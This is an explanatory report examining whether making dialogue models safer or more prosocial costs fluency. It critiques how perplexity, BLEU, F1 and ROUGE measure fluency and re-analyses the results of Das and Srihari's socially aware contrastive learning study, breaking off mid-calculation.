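# Does making dialogue models safer cost fluency?

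## What do "fluent" and "prosocial" mean here, and how are they measured?

A dialogue model is a language model that replies to a user in conversation, generating one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Such models learn from text written by people, some of it abusive, and they tend to agree with the user. In *PROSOCIALDIALOG*, Kim, Yu and colleagues (2022) gave three well-known models of the time a remark from someone who had seen a person overdose and told nobody, and all three condoned the silence.

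Researchers can make a model's replies safer by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on chosen examples, or by putting examples and instructions in its prompt. They can also alter its decoding, the procedure that picks tokens from the model's probabilities, or edit its internal activations while it runs. All of these are forms of steering. A long-standing worry is that steering makes replies stilted, repetitive or garbled. A fluency cost is a loss of linguistic quality caused by steering.

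Suppose a user writes, "I'm going to pull the fire alarm at work as a prank." One model replies, "That sounds like a great prank. People will love it." Another changes the subject with "Do you want to talk about something else?", a stock line that Kim and colleagues quote from an earlier safety system. A third objects, "Please don't. Someone could get hurt running out, and it wastes the firefighters' time."

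All three replies are grammatical. The endorsement and the objection are also relevant to what the user said, while the stock line would fit any conversation. The stock line and the objection are both safe, because neither encourages the prank. Only the objection is prosocial, which is a stricter standard than safety. Kim and colleagues define prosocial behaviour as following social norms and benefiting others or society. Engagingness is a separate quality. Roller, Dinan and colleagues (2020), in *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot*, measured it by showing judges two conversations and asking, "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?" A judge who enjoys pranks might well choose the model that endorsed this one.

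A reply can be grammatical but lack coherence, meaning that its parts don't fit together. *Improving Dialog Safety using Socially Aware Contrastive Learning* (Das and Srihari, 2024) gives an example from its own system. A user recommends that women gouge out eyes with their nails. The model responds with two grammatical but unrelated sentences, first calling this a bad idea and then saying that women are just as capable as men.

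### What researchers have called fluency

Researchers have used "fluency" to mean nearly all of these qualities. Howcroft, Belz and colleagues (2020), in *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation*, reviewed 165 papers on language generation and used each paper's definitions and questions to work out what the human judges had rated. "Fluency" had 15 meanings, more than any other term, including grammaticality, readability, resemblance to human writing and overall quality. Just over half the papers defined none of their criteria.

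Dialogue papers also defined fluency inconsistently. Finch and Choi (2020) surveyed 20 papers in *Towards Unified Dialogue System Evaluation* and found 21 differently named qualities. Nine of the papers had judges rate fluency; one explained it as whether the reply was understandable, another as whether each sentence had correct grammar. One paper used "fluent" to define coherence, meaning a dialogue without irrelevant or illogical replies. *Towards Standard Criteria for human evaluation of Chatbots* (2021) lists other definitions, including how likely it is that a human wrote the reply. *Rubrik's Cube* (2025), a rubric for judging explanations, leaves out fluency because it overlaps with grammaticality and conciseness.

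Tables of automatic scores also use "fluency" loosely. Das and Srihari list perplexity, F1, BLEU and ROUGE-L under the heading "Fluency". Finch and Choi instead describe BLEU and ROUGE as measures of similarity to a human reply, and perplexity as a measure of how well the model fits the conversations in a dataset. Neither of these descriptions covers whether the model's own reply is well written.

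Recent work on steering often uses another language model to score replies. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, use GPT-4.1 mini to score each reply from 0 to 4 on how well it expresses the intended trait, how well it follows the instruction, and how good its language is. They combine the three scores with a harmonic mean, so one very low score pulls the result down. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) instructs its fluency judge to ignore false claims and a casual tone, and scores relevance separately. *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a classifier, trained on examples of acceptable and unacceptable sentences, that scores each text between 0 and 1. The usual threshold for calling a text fluent is 0.95.

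Some rubrics still mix these qualities. The coherence rubric in *Model vs. User* (2026) also covers grammar, vocabulary and natural phrasing. It allows short, well-formed replies in its top band and lists a complete non-response as a sign of the bottom band, so the stock line about changing the subject could be scored in either band.

Fluency here means only the linguistic quality of the reply. Relevance, engagingness and safety can rise or fall independently of it.

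### Perplexity

Perplexity expresses how improbable a text is according to a model, per token. It is the exponential of the mean negative log probability:

perplexity = exp( −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N )

Here N is the number of tokens, and each p is the probability the model gave to that token, given the conversation and the earlier tokens of the reply. For example, if each word of "Someone could get hurt" is one token and the model gives the four tokens probabilities of 1/8, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, the negative logarithms are 2.08, 1.39, 1.39 and 0.69. Their mean is 1.39, and the perplexity is the exponential of that mean, which is 4. A model choosing among four equally likely tokens at each step would have the same perplexity. In a short reply, one unlikely token can dominate the result. If the model had given "hurt" a probability of only 1/128, the perplexity would have been 11.3.

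Researchers put two very different kinds of text into this formula.

Reference perplexity measures how well a model predicts the reference reply (also called the gold reply), which is the human-written reply in the dataset for a given conversation. The tested model processes the conversation and the human reply without generating a reply of its own, and the researcher records how probable the model found each token of the human reply. If reference perplexity rises after steering, the model has become worse at predicting what people wrote in that dataset.

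That limitation matters in practice because the quality of a reply also depends on decoding. When Roller and colleagues forced a model with 2.7 billion parameters to write at least 20 tokens per reply, judges preferred it to the unconstrained version in 83% of comparisons, although both versions had the same weights and therefore the same reference perplexity. Similarly, in Das and Srihari's table, the baseline and two methods that keep its weights and intervene only in decoding all have a perplexity of 12.31. Because these values match to the second decimal, they almost certainly come from the baseline's unaltered probabilities, in which case they don't show whether the altered decoding damaged the text.

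Output perplexity is calculated on replies that the tested model has generated, using probabilities from a scoring model, which is often a separate model. Changes in decoding do affect it. Garbled text gets a high perplexity because a competent scoring model gives it a low probability. But a well-written reply also gets a high perplexity if it is unexpected, while stock phrases and repetition get a low one. The canned change of subject could easily score best of the three replies to the prankster.

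Both kinds of perplexity depend on the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens. In the example above, the whole text had a probability of 1/256, spread over four tokens. If a tokenizer cut the same text into eight tokens with the same total probability, perplexity would fall from 4 to 2, even though the prediction would be no better. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, work out an extreme case. An untrained model that spreads its probability evenly over its vocabulary has a mean loss equal to the logarithm of the vocabulary size, so its perplexity equals the vocabulary size. Among such models, the one with the smallest vocabulary gets the best perplexity. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) describes the same distortion across languages. When a tokenizer breaks an unfamiliar script into many small units, perplexity drops even though the model does not know the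 language.

Roller and colleagues report a perplexity on Reddit conversations of 25.6 for their smallest model and 13.3 and 12.2 for their larger ones. They warn that these values are not directly comparable, because the smallest model used a vocabulary of 55,000 tokens and the others used one of 8,000.

The usual remedy is to divide by the length of the text in bytes. *zip2zip* (2025) reports a byte-level perplexity for this reason, and *Byte Language Models* (2026) converts the loss into bits per byte:

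bits per byte = (tokens ÷ bytes) × (mean negative log probability per token ÷ ln 2)

"Someone could get hurt" is 22 bytes long, so if encoding it takes 8 bits, the score is 0.36 bits per byte, whether the tokenizer splits it into four pieces or eight. Schaeffer and Koyejo show that this measure is still not fully neutral, because it ranks even untrained models by their tokenizers. Among those models, the best value for English web text comes at a vocabulary of about 24,000. For studies of steering, the safe comparison is between a model and its unsteered version, with the same tokenizer and test replies.

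### Word overlap

The other common scores compare the words of a generated reply with those of the reference reply.

F1 combines precision, the share of the reply's words that appear in the reference, with recall, the share of the reference's words that appear in the reply. It equals twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in the two texts.

BLEU, a metric from machine translation, measures precision for word sequences as well as single words. BLEU-4 is the geometric mean of the precisions for sequences of one to four words, and BLEU-2 uses only single words and pairs. If the reply is shorter than the reference, BLEU multiplies this mean by a penalty of exp(1 − r/c), where r is the length of the reference and c is the length of the reply.

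ROUGE was designed to evaluate summaries. ROUGE-1 counts the words that two texts share, and ROUGE-2 counts the pairs of consecutive words they share. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed, and computes precision, recall and their harmonic mean from its length.

We can score the three replies to the prankster against two invented prosocial references. Reference A is "That sounds like a mean prank. Someone could get hurt if people ignore the next alarm." Reference B is "Please don't do it. Someone could get hurt, and you could get in serious trouble." The scores run from 0 to 100 and ignore capitalization and punctuation.

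| Reply | F1 (A) | BLEU-2 (A) | ROUGE-L (A) | F1 (B) | BLEU-2 (B) | ROUGE-L (B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the prank | 46 | 25 | 46 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Changes the subject | 0 | 0 | 0 | 17 | 0 | 17 |
| Objects | 33 | 25 | 33 | 55 | 39 | 48 |

Against reference A, the reply that cheers the prankster on scores higher than the objection on F1 and ROUGE-L and ties with it on BLEU-2. That reply opens with the same words as the reference, and the switch from "mean" to "great" reverses the meaning by changing only one word. Against reference B, the objection scores much higher. The stock line scores badly against both references, though its English is fine. F1 also ignores grammar, so putting a reply's words in a different order doesn't change its score.

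Over thousands of test replies, such accidents of wording partly average out, and replies of the same kind as the references tend to score higher. Even good systems get low scores, because two people who object to the same remark seldom choose the same words. Prost, the dialogue model that Kim and colleagues trained on their own data, has an F1 of about 30 and a BLEU-4 of about 4 on that data. Finch and Choi note that such automatic scores also correlate only weakly with human judgements.

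### Prosociality

Much of the work on prosocial replies relies on ProsocialDialog, a dataset that Kim and colleagues built. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, wrote the problematic side of each conversation, and paid crowdworkers wrote the prosocial side. No large collection of such conversations between people existed, and asking people to write toxic remarks could have harmed them.

Each dialogue started from a situation in one of three existing collections of moral and offensive material. GPT-3 turned the situation into a first-person remark, wrote a question from the other speaker, and answered it as the wrongdoer. A worker then picked or wrote one or two rules of thumb and based a reply on them. These rules are one-sentence social norms, such as "It's wrong to pull a fire alarm when there's no fire". Workers were instructed to show empathy and suggest better behaviour, not merely criticise.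 GPT-3 then continued the conversation and a worker answered again, up to six turns in all. Other workers checked the dialogues for incoherent or harsh passages, and 13.9% were re-annotated after the first check. The dataset has 58,137 dialogues and about 160,000 different rules of thumb.

Three annotators then labelled each of the problematic speaker's turns with one of three categories. "Casual" means that nothing in the turn is socially unacceptable. "Needs caution" covers rude, unethical, biased or potentially dangerous remarks. "Needs intervention" covers cases where a human should step in, such as medical emergencies and threats of violence. The three votes give each turn one of five final labels. A single vote for intervention is enough for "needs intervention". Otherwise, no votes for caution gives "casual", one gives "possibly needs caution", two give "probably needs caution" and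 three give "needs caution".

Agreement among the annotators, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.49, about halfway between chance (0) and perfect agreement (1). Kim and colleagues call this good, and they use graded labels to preserve the disagreement.

Researchers use this material to measure prosociality in two ways, one of which is to ask people. Kim and colleagues showed judges pairs of replies and asked which was more prosocial, more engaged, more respectful, more coherent in context, and better overall. Das and Srihari asked their judges the same five questions. None of the questions is about grammar or natural phrasing, so these evaluations measure fluency only indirectly.

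The other way is to use a safety classifier, a model trained to label text as safe or unsafe. Das and Srihari trained one on the ProsocialDialog labels and reported what percentage of generated replies fell into each category of caution or intervention. It correctly labeled 76.7% of the dataset's test items. On generated replies, its chance-corrected agreement with a human annotator (kappa) ranged from 0.48 to 0.67, depending on the model that produced them. The labels are also mismatched to this use, because in ProsocialDialog they describe the troubling remarks, while the classifier applies them to the replies.

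Classifiers can also mislabel objections as offensive. Kim and colleagues tested two versions of Prost on toxic remarks from Reddit. The version that first generates a rule of thumb disagreed with the remarks 38.7% of the time, compared with 14.8% for the plain version, but a classifier also flagged more of its replies as offensive (19.3% against 6.0%). Kim and colleagues suspect that the classifier was reacting to the vocabulary of the objections, which have to name the prejudice they reject. The choice of instrument can make an even larger difference. When Roller and colleagues tested one model without safety-minded fine-tuning, a list of banned words flagged 0.10% of its replies as unsafe, while a trained classifier flagged 12.1%.

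All of these numbers depend on the norms of a particular group. The 212 workers on ProsocialDialog lived in the United States or Canada. Of the 85% who answered a survey, 73% were white, 62% leaned liberal and 20% leaned conservative. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the rules of thumb mainly reflect US culture and that agreement among workers doesn't make a judgment morally correct.

Their sample dialogues show that a reference reply can be contestable. One speaker wants to cut ties with relatives who threw them out after an abortion, and the worker's reply recommends reconciliation because "Family should always be there for one another no matter what." In another dialogue, a worker counters a hateful remark about Asians by asking "who going to make all that delicious Chinese food", which is ungrammatical and relies on a stereotype. But when such a line is the reference reply, a model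 gets a lower perplexity for predicting it well and a higher BLEU for repeating its wording.

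## Which study reported safer replies with no loss of fluency, and how strong is it?

Das and Srihari trained a small dialogue model to reply more prosocially in everyday conversation, and its fluency and safety scores both improved. On EmpatheticDialogues, a dataset of about 25,000 conversations about emotional situations, perplexity fell from 12.31 to 7.37 and BLEU-4 rose from 3.62 to 4.97. The share of replies that a classifier labelled "needs intervention" fell from 6.5% to 0.9%. They included the fluency scores to check for a trade-off, and concluded that fluency and prosociality go together in casual conversation.

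These numbers are good evidence that the new model imitates the reference replies better than the baseline did, but much weaker evidence that its replies are well written. They also don't isolate the effect of making a model safer, because the baseline had already trained on ProsocialDialog.

Das and Srihari began by auditing four models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each one on ProsocialDialog and then on EmpatheticDialogues, and ran a classifier over samples of 500 replies. The classifier labeled a considerable share of the replies "needs intervention", even when the user's remark was casual. They argue that a model trained on openly hostile conversations may give a trivial answer to a serious but subtle remark, or carry its disapproval over into harmless small talk.

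### How the method works

The main experiments trained T5-base, a Google model with 220 million parameters, first on ProsocialDialog and then on one of four casual datasets: DailyDialog, EmpatheticDialogues, PersonaChat or BlendedSkillTalk. The casual datasets have no rules of thumb, so another model generated one for each conversation. The dialogue model received only the previous turn, not the whole conversation.

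Ordinary fine-tuning uses a loss that raises the probability of the reference reply, token by token. Das and Srihari kept this loss and added a contrastive loss, which compares whole replies and trains the model to tell better from worse. They adapted the contrastive loss from *CoNT* by An, Feng and colleagues (2022), a training framework for tasks such as translation and summarization.

The procedure first collects candidate replies for each training conversation. The model being trained generates some, and a second T5 model generates deliberately unsafe ones. Das and Srihari trained the second model on the worst material in the Moral Integrity Corpus, a collection of 38,000 prompts and replies annotated with moral judgements. They kept the second model's replies that were most similar to remarks labelled in ProsocialDialog as needing intervention. In the second stage, they also added replies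 from unrelated conversations.

Each candidate then gets a score:

ranking score = BLEU against the reference reply × probability that the reply is social

The probability comes from a classifier trained on ProsocialDialog. Suppose an unsafe candidate has a BLEU of 0.20 and a 2% probability of being social. Its score is 0.004, so it ranks low despite its overlap with the reference. A candidate with the same BLEU and a probability of 50% scores 0.10. That beats a reply with a 98% probability and a BLEU of 0.05, which scores 0.049. A reply can therefore be clearly prosocial and still rank low because its wording differs from the reference. (These numbers are invented.)

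The model represents the conversation and each candidate as vectors. For every pair of candidates, the contrastive loss is:

pair loss = max(0, s(worse) − s(better) + margin)

Here s is the cosine similarity between a candidate's vector and the conversation's vector, and the ranking scores determine which candidate is better. The loss is zero when the better candidate is closer to the conversation than the worse one by at least the margin. Training sums this loss over all pairs and combines it with the ordinary loss.

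The classifier also takes part in decoding. Beam search, which builds several probable replies in parallel, produces a shortlist, and the system picks the reply with the highest value of:

α × P(social) × s(reply) + (1 − α) × P(reply)

An α of 0.4 worked best on validation data. P(reply) is the product of the token probabilities, so it is tiny for a whole sentence. For a reply of 12 tokens with a probability of one third each, it is about 0.000002 (own calculation). Unless the implementation rescales P(reply), the choice depends almost entirely on prosociality, even though the formula appears to balance prosociality and likelihood. Likelihood still matters because beam search has already dropped the improbable replies.

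### What improved

The table gives the EmpatheticDialogues results, averaged over five runs. DExperts and contrastive decoding are the two baselines that change only the decoding of the fine-tuned T5. The last column, calculated for this report, is the total for the four labels that call for caution or intervention.

| Model | Perplexity | F1 | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L | Needs intervention (%) | Any of the four labels (%) |
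|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned T5 (baseline) | 12.31 | 15.22 | 3.62 | 16.57 | 6.5 | 34.9 |
| DExperts | 12.31 | 18.28 | 3.89 | 16.36 | 2.6 | 32.4 |
| Contrastive decoding | 12.31 | 16.13 | 3.71 | 16.50 | 1.8 | 30.6 |
| Full method | 7.37 | 19.91 | 4.97 | 18.83 | 0.9 | 13.7 |
| No prosocial reranking in decoding | 7.77 | 17.54 | 4.27 | 18.32 | 1.8 | 14.0 |
| No prosocial reranking in training | 8.38 | 16.88 | 4.11 | 17.97 | 1.6 | 15.2 |
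| No generated unsafe replies | 8.41 | 16.81 | 3.83 | 17.77 | 4.9 | 22.5 |
| No rules of thumb | 8.23 | 17.93 | 4.23 | 17.86 | 1.8 | 15.4 |
| No first stage, no ranking-based loss | 8.61 | 16.77 | 3.99 | 17.78 | 1.7 | 17.3 |

If these are reference perplexities, the drop from 12.31 to 7.37 means the model gave the tokens of the human replies about 1.67 times as much probability, on geometric average. That would be a large change for one model size and one dataset.

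On the other casual datasets, Das and Srihari compared their method only with DExperts, and the results went in the same direction. Each cell gives the DExperts score first.

| Dataset | Perplexity | BLEU-4 | Needs intervention (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DailyDialog | 7.93 → 5.82 | 2.32 → 2.98 | 2.8 → 1.8 |
| EmpatheticDialogues | 12.31 → 7.37 | 3.89 → 4.97 | 2.6 → 0.9 |
| PersonaChat | 8.99 → 8.62 | 3.97 → 4.74 | 2.3 → 0.6 |
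| BlendedSkillTalk | 10.47 → 8.23 | 1.92 → 2.13 | 1.8 → 0.6 |

The most commonly cited result is the 40% drop in perplexity on EmpatheticDialogues, which is by far the largest. On PersonaChat, perplexity fell by only 4%, and the mildest warning label became slightly more common (1.5% to 2.0%). Das and Srihari don't report variation between runs, so readers can't tell whether differences that small are noise.

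Das and Srihari also tested the first-stage models on ProsocialDialog itself. When the models were given the human annotator's rule of thumb, the new training lowered perplexity from 7.47 to 4.12 and raised BLEU-4 from 3.45 to 7.63. The share of replies labelled as needing intervention, the most serious label, fell from 33.1% to 21.2%. For larger models, with up to 11 billion parameters, they reported only that fewer replies needed intervention and gave no fluency scores, so the evidence on fluency comes from T5-base alone.

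### The training rewards word overlap

BLEU is one of the fluency scores and also a factor in the training score, so the evaluation rewards the model for sharing word sequences with the reference, which it was trained to do. F1 and ROUGE-L also measure overlap with the reference, so they aren't independent confirmation.

This kind of training loss tends to raise BLEU, which measures overlap with reference text, even without a prosociality score. An and colleagues tested their framework on ten benchmarks, and it beat ordinary training on all of them. For example, a small T5 model's BLEU score on Romanian–English translation rose from 28.21 to 30.91.

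The gain may still be real. An and colleagues also worried about overfitting to overlap metrics, so they had two annotators rank outputs by fluency, coherence and personal preference, using 60 examples each from translation and summarization. In translation, their model's average rank was 2.48, where 1 is best, compared with 3.29 for ordinary training. In summarization, the ranks were 2.20 and 3.13. Rewarding BLEU can produce text that people like better, but this may not carry over to dialogue, because a source sentence determines most of what its translation should contain, while many different replies can suit the same remark.

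Das and Srihari's examples include a reply that follows its instructions but sounds less natural as a result. A user plans to keep an extra twenty dollars that a clerk handed over by mistake, and the rule of thumb is "It's good to be honest." The model answers, "It is good to be honest with a clerk." The reply is grammatical and prosocial but stilted, which is the kind of harm people fear from steering. Neither BLEU nor a safety classifier would penalize it for being stilted.

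### The perplexities don't fit together

Das and Srihari don't state how they computed perplexity, and their values fit neither reference perplexity nor output perplexity throughout.

The T5 baseline, DExperts and contrastive decoding all have the same perplexity, 12.31, which suggests that it was measured on the reference replies. The three also share a value on ProsocialDialog, 7.47.

Prosocial reranking only chooses among finished replies, so removing it from decoding should then leave perplexity unchanged as well. Instead, the method's perplexity rose from 7.37 to 7.77. This would make sense for output perplexity, which depends on the replies a system finally gives.

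Das and Srihari may have retrained the model for this ablation, in which case the difference of 0.4 could be variation between training runs, though that would be a lot for averages of five runs. Or they may have computed output perplexity for the T5 baseline and their own models, and copied the baseline's value for the two decoding methods. In that case, the drop from 12.31 to 7.37 might partly reflect blander replies, because stock phrases have low output perplexity. They may also have scored their own models on generated replies and the baselines on reference replies, which would make the comparison meaningless. The public code for *CoNT* doesn't help decide between these explanations, because its instructions cover overlap metrics but not perplexity.

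Even a clean reference perplexity would depend on more than language quality. On ProsocialDialog, the new model had a perplexity of 5.09 when it received only the conversation and 4.12 when it also received the annotator's rule of thumb. The annotator had based the reply on that rule, so the rule reveals much of the reply's content. That makes the human text easier to predict, but it is no reason to think the model's English improved. On EmpatheticDialogues, dropping the generated rules raised perplexity from 7.37 to 8.23.

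### The baseline is a poor test of the cost of safety

The last row of the ablations is the hardest to reconcile with the headline comparison. Das and Srihari skipped the first training stage, on ProsocialDialog, and trained T5 directly on EmpatheticDialogues. They also replaced the ranking-based loss that the method is named after with InfoNCE, a simpler contrastive loss that treats all bad candidates as equally bad. Perplexity was 8.61, so this version kept about three quarters of the improvement over the baseline (3.70 of 4.94 points, own calculation).

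InfoNCE is unlikely to explain this by itself. When An and colleagues added a basic version of it to a small T5 model, translation BLEU fell slightly, from 28.21 to 27.79. No other single removal raises perplexity above 8.41. Most of the gap between 12.31 and 7.37 must come from something the ablations don't isolate, such as a difference in how Das and Srihari trained or scored the baseline. They list detailed training settings for their own models but not for the fine-tuned T5.

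The baseline is also already a steered model, since it was trained on ProsocialDialog before EmpatheticDialogues. To measure how safety training affects fluency, one would start with a T5 model trained only on EmpatheticDialogues, with the ordinary loss, and then add the safety training. Das and Srihari report no such model. The closest is the version with a perplexity of 8.61, which was never trained on ProsocialDialog. The baseline's perplexity is 43% higher than that version's, which suggests that safety training greatly reduces fluency, but the full method's is 14% lower, which suggests that it improves fluency. Neither comparison settles the matter, because the systems differ in their losses and perhaps in other ways.

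### The safety scores come from a related classifier

Das and Srihari used one classifier to guide training and another to judge the result. If they had used the same one for both, the model could have learned to exploit its mistakes. But the two classifiers probably share many blind spots, because both were fine-tuned first on a large bank of moral judgements and then on ProsocialDialog. The evaluation classifier is a complete T5-base model that writes out one of the five ProsocialDialog labels and a rule of thumb. The ranking classifier, used in training, has only T5-base's encoder and returns the probability that a reply is social. It was right on 79.2% of ProsocialDialog's test items, slightly more often than the evaluation classifier.

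The evaluation classifier has a second link to the replies it scores. Das and Srihari trained it jointly with the generator of the rules of thumb that guide the final model, so the classifier may give a reply a good score for following one of those rules.

The ablations suggest that reranking replies with a sibling classifier explains little of the fall in the total for all four labels from 34.9% to 13.7%. Without reranking, the total was still only 14.0%, although the share of replies needing intervention doubled from 0.9% to 1.8%. The generated unsafe replies contributed more, as the total was 22.5% without them. Oddly, it was only 17.3% when InfoNCE replaced the ranking-based loss, even though the model learns from the unsafe replies through that loss. The InfoNCE version may still have used them, but Das and Srihari don't specify this.

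### What human judges preferred

Human judges provide a check that doesn't depend on either classifier. For each comparison, Das and Srihari drew 200 test items and had at least two annotators judge pairs of replies. The table gives the percentage of comparisons their model won, then the percentage its opponent won, and the rest were ties. Prost has 2.7 billion parameters, and COSMO is a 3-billion-parameter dialogue model whose training data included ProsocialDialog.

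| Opponent | Prosocial | Engaged | Respectful | Coherent | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prost | 40.4 / 17.0 | 28.2 / 15.6 | 28.35 / 28.45 | 23.5 / 18.2 | 30.0 / 23.2 |
| COSMO | 35.2 / 23.3 | 32.7 / 34.2 | 32.2 / 28.7 | 39.5 / 27.2 | 33.5 / 30.7 |
| GPT-4 | 28.9 / 33.6 | 11.6 / 44.9 | 8.3 / 78.7 | 17.5 / 72.3 | 24.3 / 45.9 |

The judges clearly found the model more prosocial than Prost, which is about ten times its size. Its lead on coherence, the question closest to language quality, was small. Das and Srihari describe all the differences as statistically significant (p < 0.05), but the difference between 28.35% and 28.45% can't be, since it amounts to less than one item in 200. A sign test on 200 items, excluding ties, gives p-values of roughly 0.25 for coherence and 0.19 for overall preference (own calculation). Treating the two annotators' votes as 400 independent judgements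 lowers these only to 0.10 and 0.06. The p-value for prosociality is well below 0.05 in both calculations.

The judges found no sign that the model is less coherent than Prost, but they could have missed a modest loss of fluency because the five questions measure it only indirectly. The comparison is also with another steered model.

The judges also compared Prost with an ablated version that lacked the first stage and the ranking-based loss. The ablated version's perplexity was 8.61, close to Prost's 8.73, although the two models use different tokenizers. Despite the similar perplexities, the judges preferred Prost overall in 54.2% of comparisons and the ablated version in 20.4%.

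GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, beat Das and Srihari's model on every question. They had given GPT-4 the relevant social norm and asked for a one-sentence reply. They describe their own model as a strong competitor on prosociality, where it lost by only 4.7 points. But the judges found GPT-4 more coherent in 72.3% of comparisons and more respectful in 78.7%. A much more capable model could evidently be ahead on both prosociality and coherence. We can't tell from this comparison whether GPT-4 would have written better without the norm in its prompt.

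Das and Srihari report that their models performed best on every casual dataset in a later human evaluation, which used 400 items from each.

### Were the reference replies prosocial?

Das and Srihari explain the joint improvement by "the fact that most golden responses are prosocial". If people in these datasets usually answered kindly and responsibly, a model that becomes more prosocial also becomes more similar to those responses, which raises its scores.

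Two of their results fit this explanation. Including the prosociality score in decoding raised BLEU-4 from 4.27 to 4.97 and F1 from 17.54 to 19.91, even though the score doesn't use the reference reply. Adding prosociality to the ranking in training had a similar effect on BLEU-4, which was 4.11 without it. If prosocial replies had been unlike the references, these changes should have lowered the overlap.

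The other support comes from an appendix, where Das and Srihari classified the utterances in the casual datasets. About 4–10% received a label other than "casual". On EmpatheticDialogues, 34.9% of the baseline's replies received such labels, compared with 13.7% of the full method's, so the method brought the replies closer to the data in this respect.

But the appendix doesn't establish that most references are prosocial. A "casual" utterance may not be prosocial. "I had pasta for dinner," for example, doesn't benefit anyone. The count also covers all utterances, while the explanation depends on how people replied to remarks that called for care. And the explanation doesn't account for why the baseline, which was trained on the same human replies from EmpatheticDialogues, imitated them so much worse.

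Das and Srihari did not measure what share of the reference replies were prosocial. Their explanation predicts that the gains in BLEU and perplexity would shrink or reverse where the reference is not prosocial, but they did not score those conversations separately.

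## Why might prosocial reference replies make the cost disappear?

Das and Srihari attributed their better scores to prosocial reference replies, which a safer model's replies resemble more closely. They did not work out how large that gain could be, but a simple calculation gives an estimate. The calculations below are this report's own unless a source is cited.

### A model with two kinds of reply

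Suppose every reply is either safe or unsafe, and a share r of the reference replies is unsafe. In each conversation, the tested model gives unsafe replies a total probability of u before steering and v afterwards. Steering doesn't change the relative probabilities of replies within either group, so if one safe reply was twice as probable as another, it still is.

Steering then multiplies the probability of every safe reply by (1 − v)/(1 − u), and that of every unsafe reply by v/u. If the unsafe share falls from 10% to 1%, each safe reply becomes 1.1 times as probable and each unsafe reply a tenth as probable. The log loss of a reply is the negative natural logarithm of its probability, in units called nats. Averaged over the references, it changes by:

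change in loss per reply = −(1 − r) ln((1 − v)/(1 − u)) − r ln(v/u)

The first term is the gain on safe references and the second is the penalty on unsafe ones. The slope of this expression with respect to v is (1 − r)/(1 − v) − r/v, which is zero when v = r. Reducing the model's unsafe share therefore improves the score until the model is as safe as its references, and reducing it further makes the score worse.

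Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use a more general version of this argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They multiply the model's probabilities for a set of texts by a common factor, then rescale all the probabilities to sum to one. The slope of the loss equals the gap between the model's total probability for that set and the set's share of the data, so shifting probability to narrow any gap lowers the loss. They apply this to texts above a certain probability, but it applies equally to unsafe replies.

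The formula also has the same form as one in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) for a model answering yes-or-no questions. The paper shows that when a model becomes more confident, its perplexity improves only if its accuracy rises enough to match. Steering makes a dialogue model more confident that the reply should be safe but leaves the references unchanged.

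### How far perplexity moves

The table shows what happens when steering cuts the unsafe share from 10% to 1%, for references that differ in safety. It assumes 15 tokens per reply, since utterances in EmpatheticDialogues average 13.7 words, according to Kim and colleagues, and tokenizers usually produce somewhat more tokens than words.

| Unsafe share of references | Change in loss per reply (nats) | Change in perplexity |
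|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.095 | −0.6% |
| 2% | −0.047 | −0.3% |
| 4% | +0.001 | 0.0% |
| 10% | +0.144 | +1.0% |
| 20% | +0.384 | +2.6% |

The same steering appears to help when measured against one set of reference replies and hurt against another, breaking even when about 4% of the references are unsafe. But perplexity changes little in any of these cases, even though steering eliminates nine out of ten of the model's unsafe replies.

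When the references are mostly safe, making the model safer than the references raises the loss only slightly above its minimum. If 2% of the references are unsafe, the loss is lowest when the model's unsafe share, v, is also 2%. At that point it has fallen by 0.051 nats from its starting value, and at v = 1% it has still fallen by 0.047. The loss would exceed its starting value only if v dropped below about 0.06%.

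In the 10% row, the unsteered model is already as safe as its references, so making it safer can only worsen its perplexity. This poses a difficulty for Das and Srihari's explanation, because their T5 baseline had already trained on the human replies in EmpatheticDialogues. By the argument from Kalai and colleagues, ordinary training on human replies pulls u towards r, so the baseline's unsafe share should have been close to that of the replies before the new method was applied.

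The classifier's labels suggest otherwise, since it flagged a far larger share of the baseline's replies than of the human utterances. The earlier training on ProsocialDialog may have left the baseline's probabilities poorly matched to the references. But the difference in flagged shares could also come from beam search, which picks only highly probable replies, or from the classifier's errors on generated text. If so, the probabilities may already have matched the references, and safer replies could improve perplexity little or not at all.

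It is also uncertain how safe the references are. Kim and colleagues ran a sentiment classifier over several dialogue datasets, including EmpatheticDialogues, and found them mostly agreeable in tone. But an agreeable reply can still be unsafe, like the one that encouraged the fire alarm prank.

### How far word overlap moves

Word overlap can improve for the same reason. If safe replies have an average overlap of 0.20 with the references and unsafe replies 0.10, cutting unsafe replies from 10% to 1% raises the mean from 0.190 to 0.199. That is an increase of almost 5%, although no individual reply is better written.

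Overlap has a different turning point. Suppose a reply scores 0.20 against a reference of its own kind (safe or unsafe) and 0.10 against one of the other kind. If 20% of the references are unsafe, safe replies average 0.18 and unsafe ones 0.12, so the same steering raises the mean from 0.174 to 0.179, while perplexity on those references gets 2.6% worse. Under these assumptions, making the model safer keeps improving overlap as long as more than half the references are safe, even after the model is safer than the people it is compared with.

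This could account for a fair part of the overlap gains that Das and Srihari reported, which were 31% for F1 and 37% for BLEU-4. If flagged replies scored half as much as the others, cutting their share from 34.9% to 13.7% would raise the mean by 13%. To get a rise of 33%, flagged replies would need to have no overlap with the references at all. That is implausible for F1, which counts even common words such as "you" and "the". (BLEU is often computed over a whole test set and not as a mean of separate scores, so the comparison is rougher there.)

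### The reported fall in perplexity is too large

The drop in perplexity from 12.31 to 7.37 amounts to 0.51 nats per token, or about 7.7 nats for a 15-token reply. Completely removing a 10% unsafe share, with perfectly safe references, would lower the loss by only −ln(0.9), or 0.105 nats for the whole reply, and reduce perplexity from 12.31 to 12.22.

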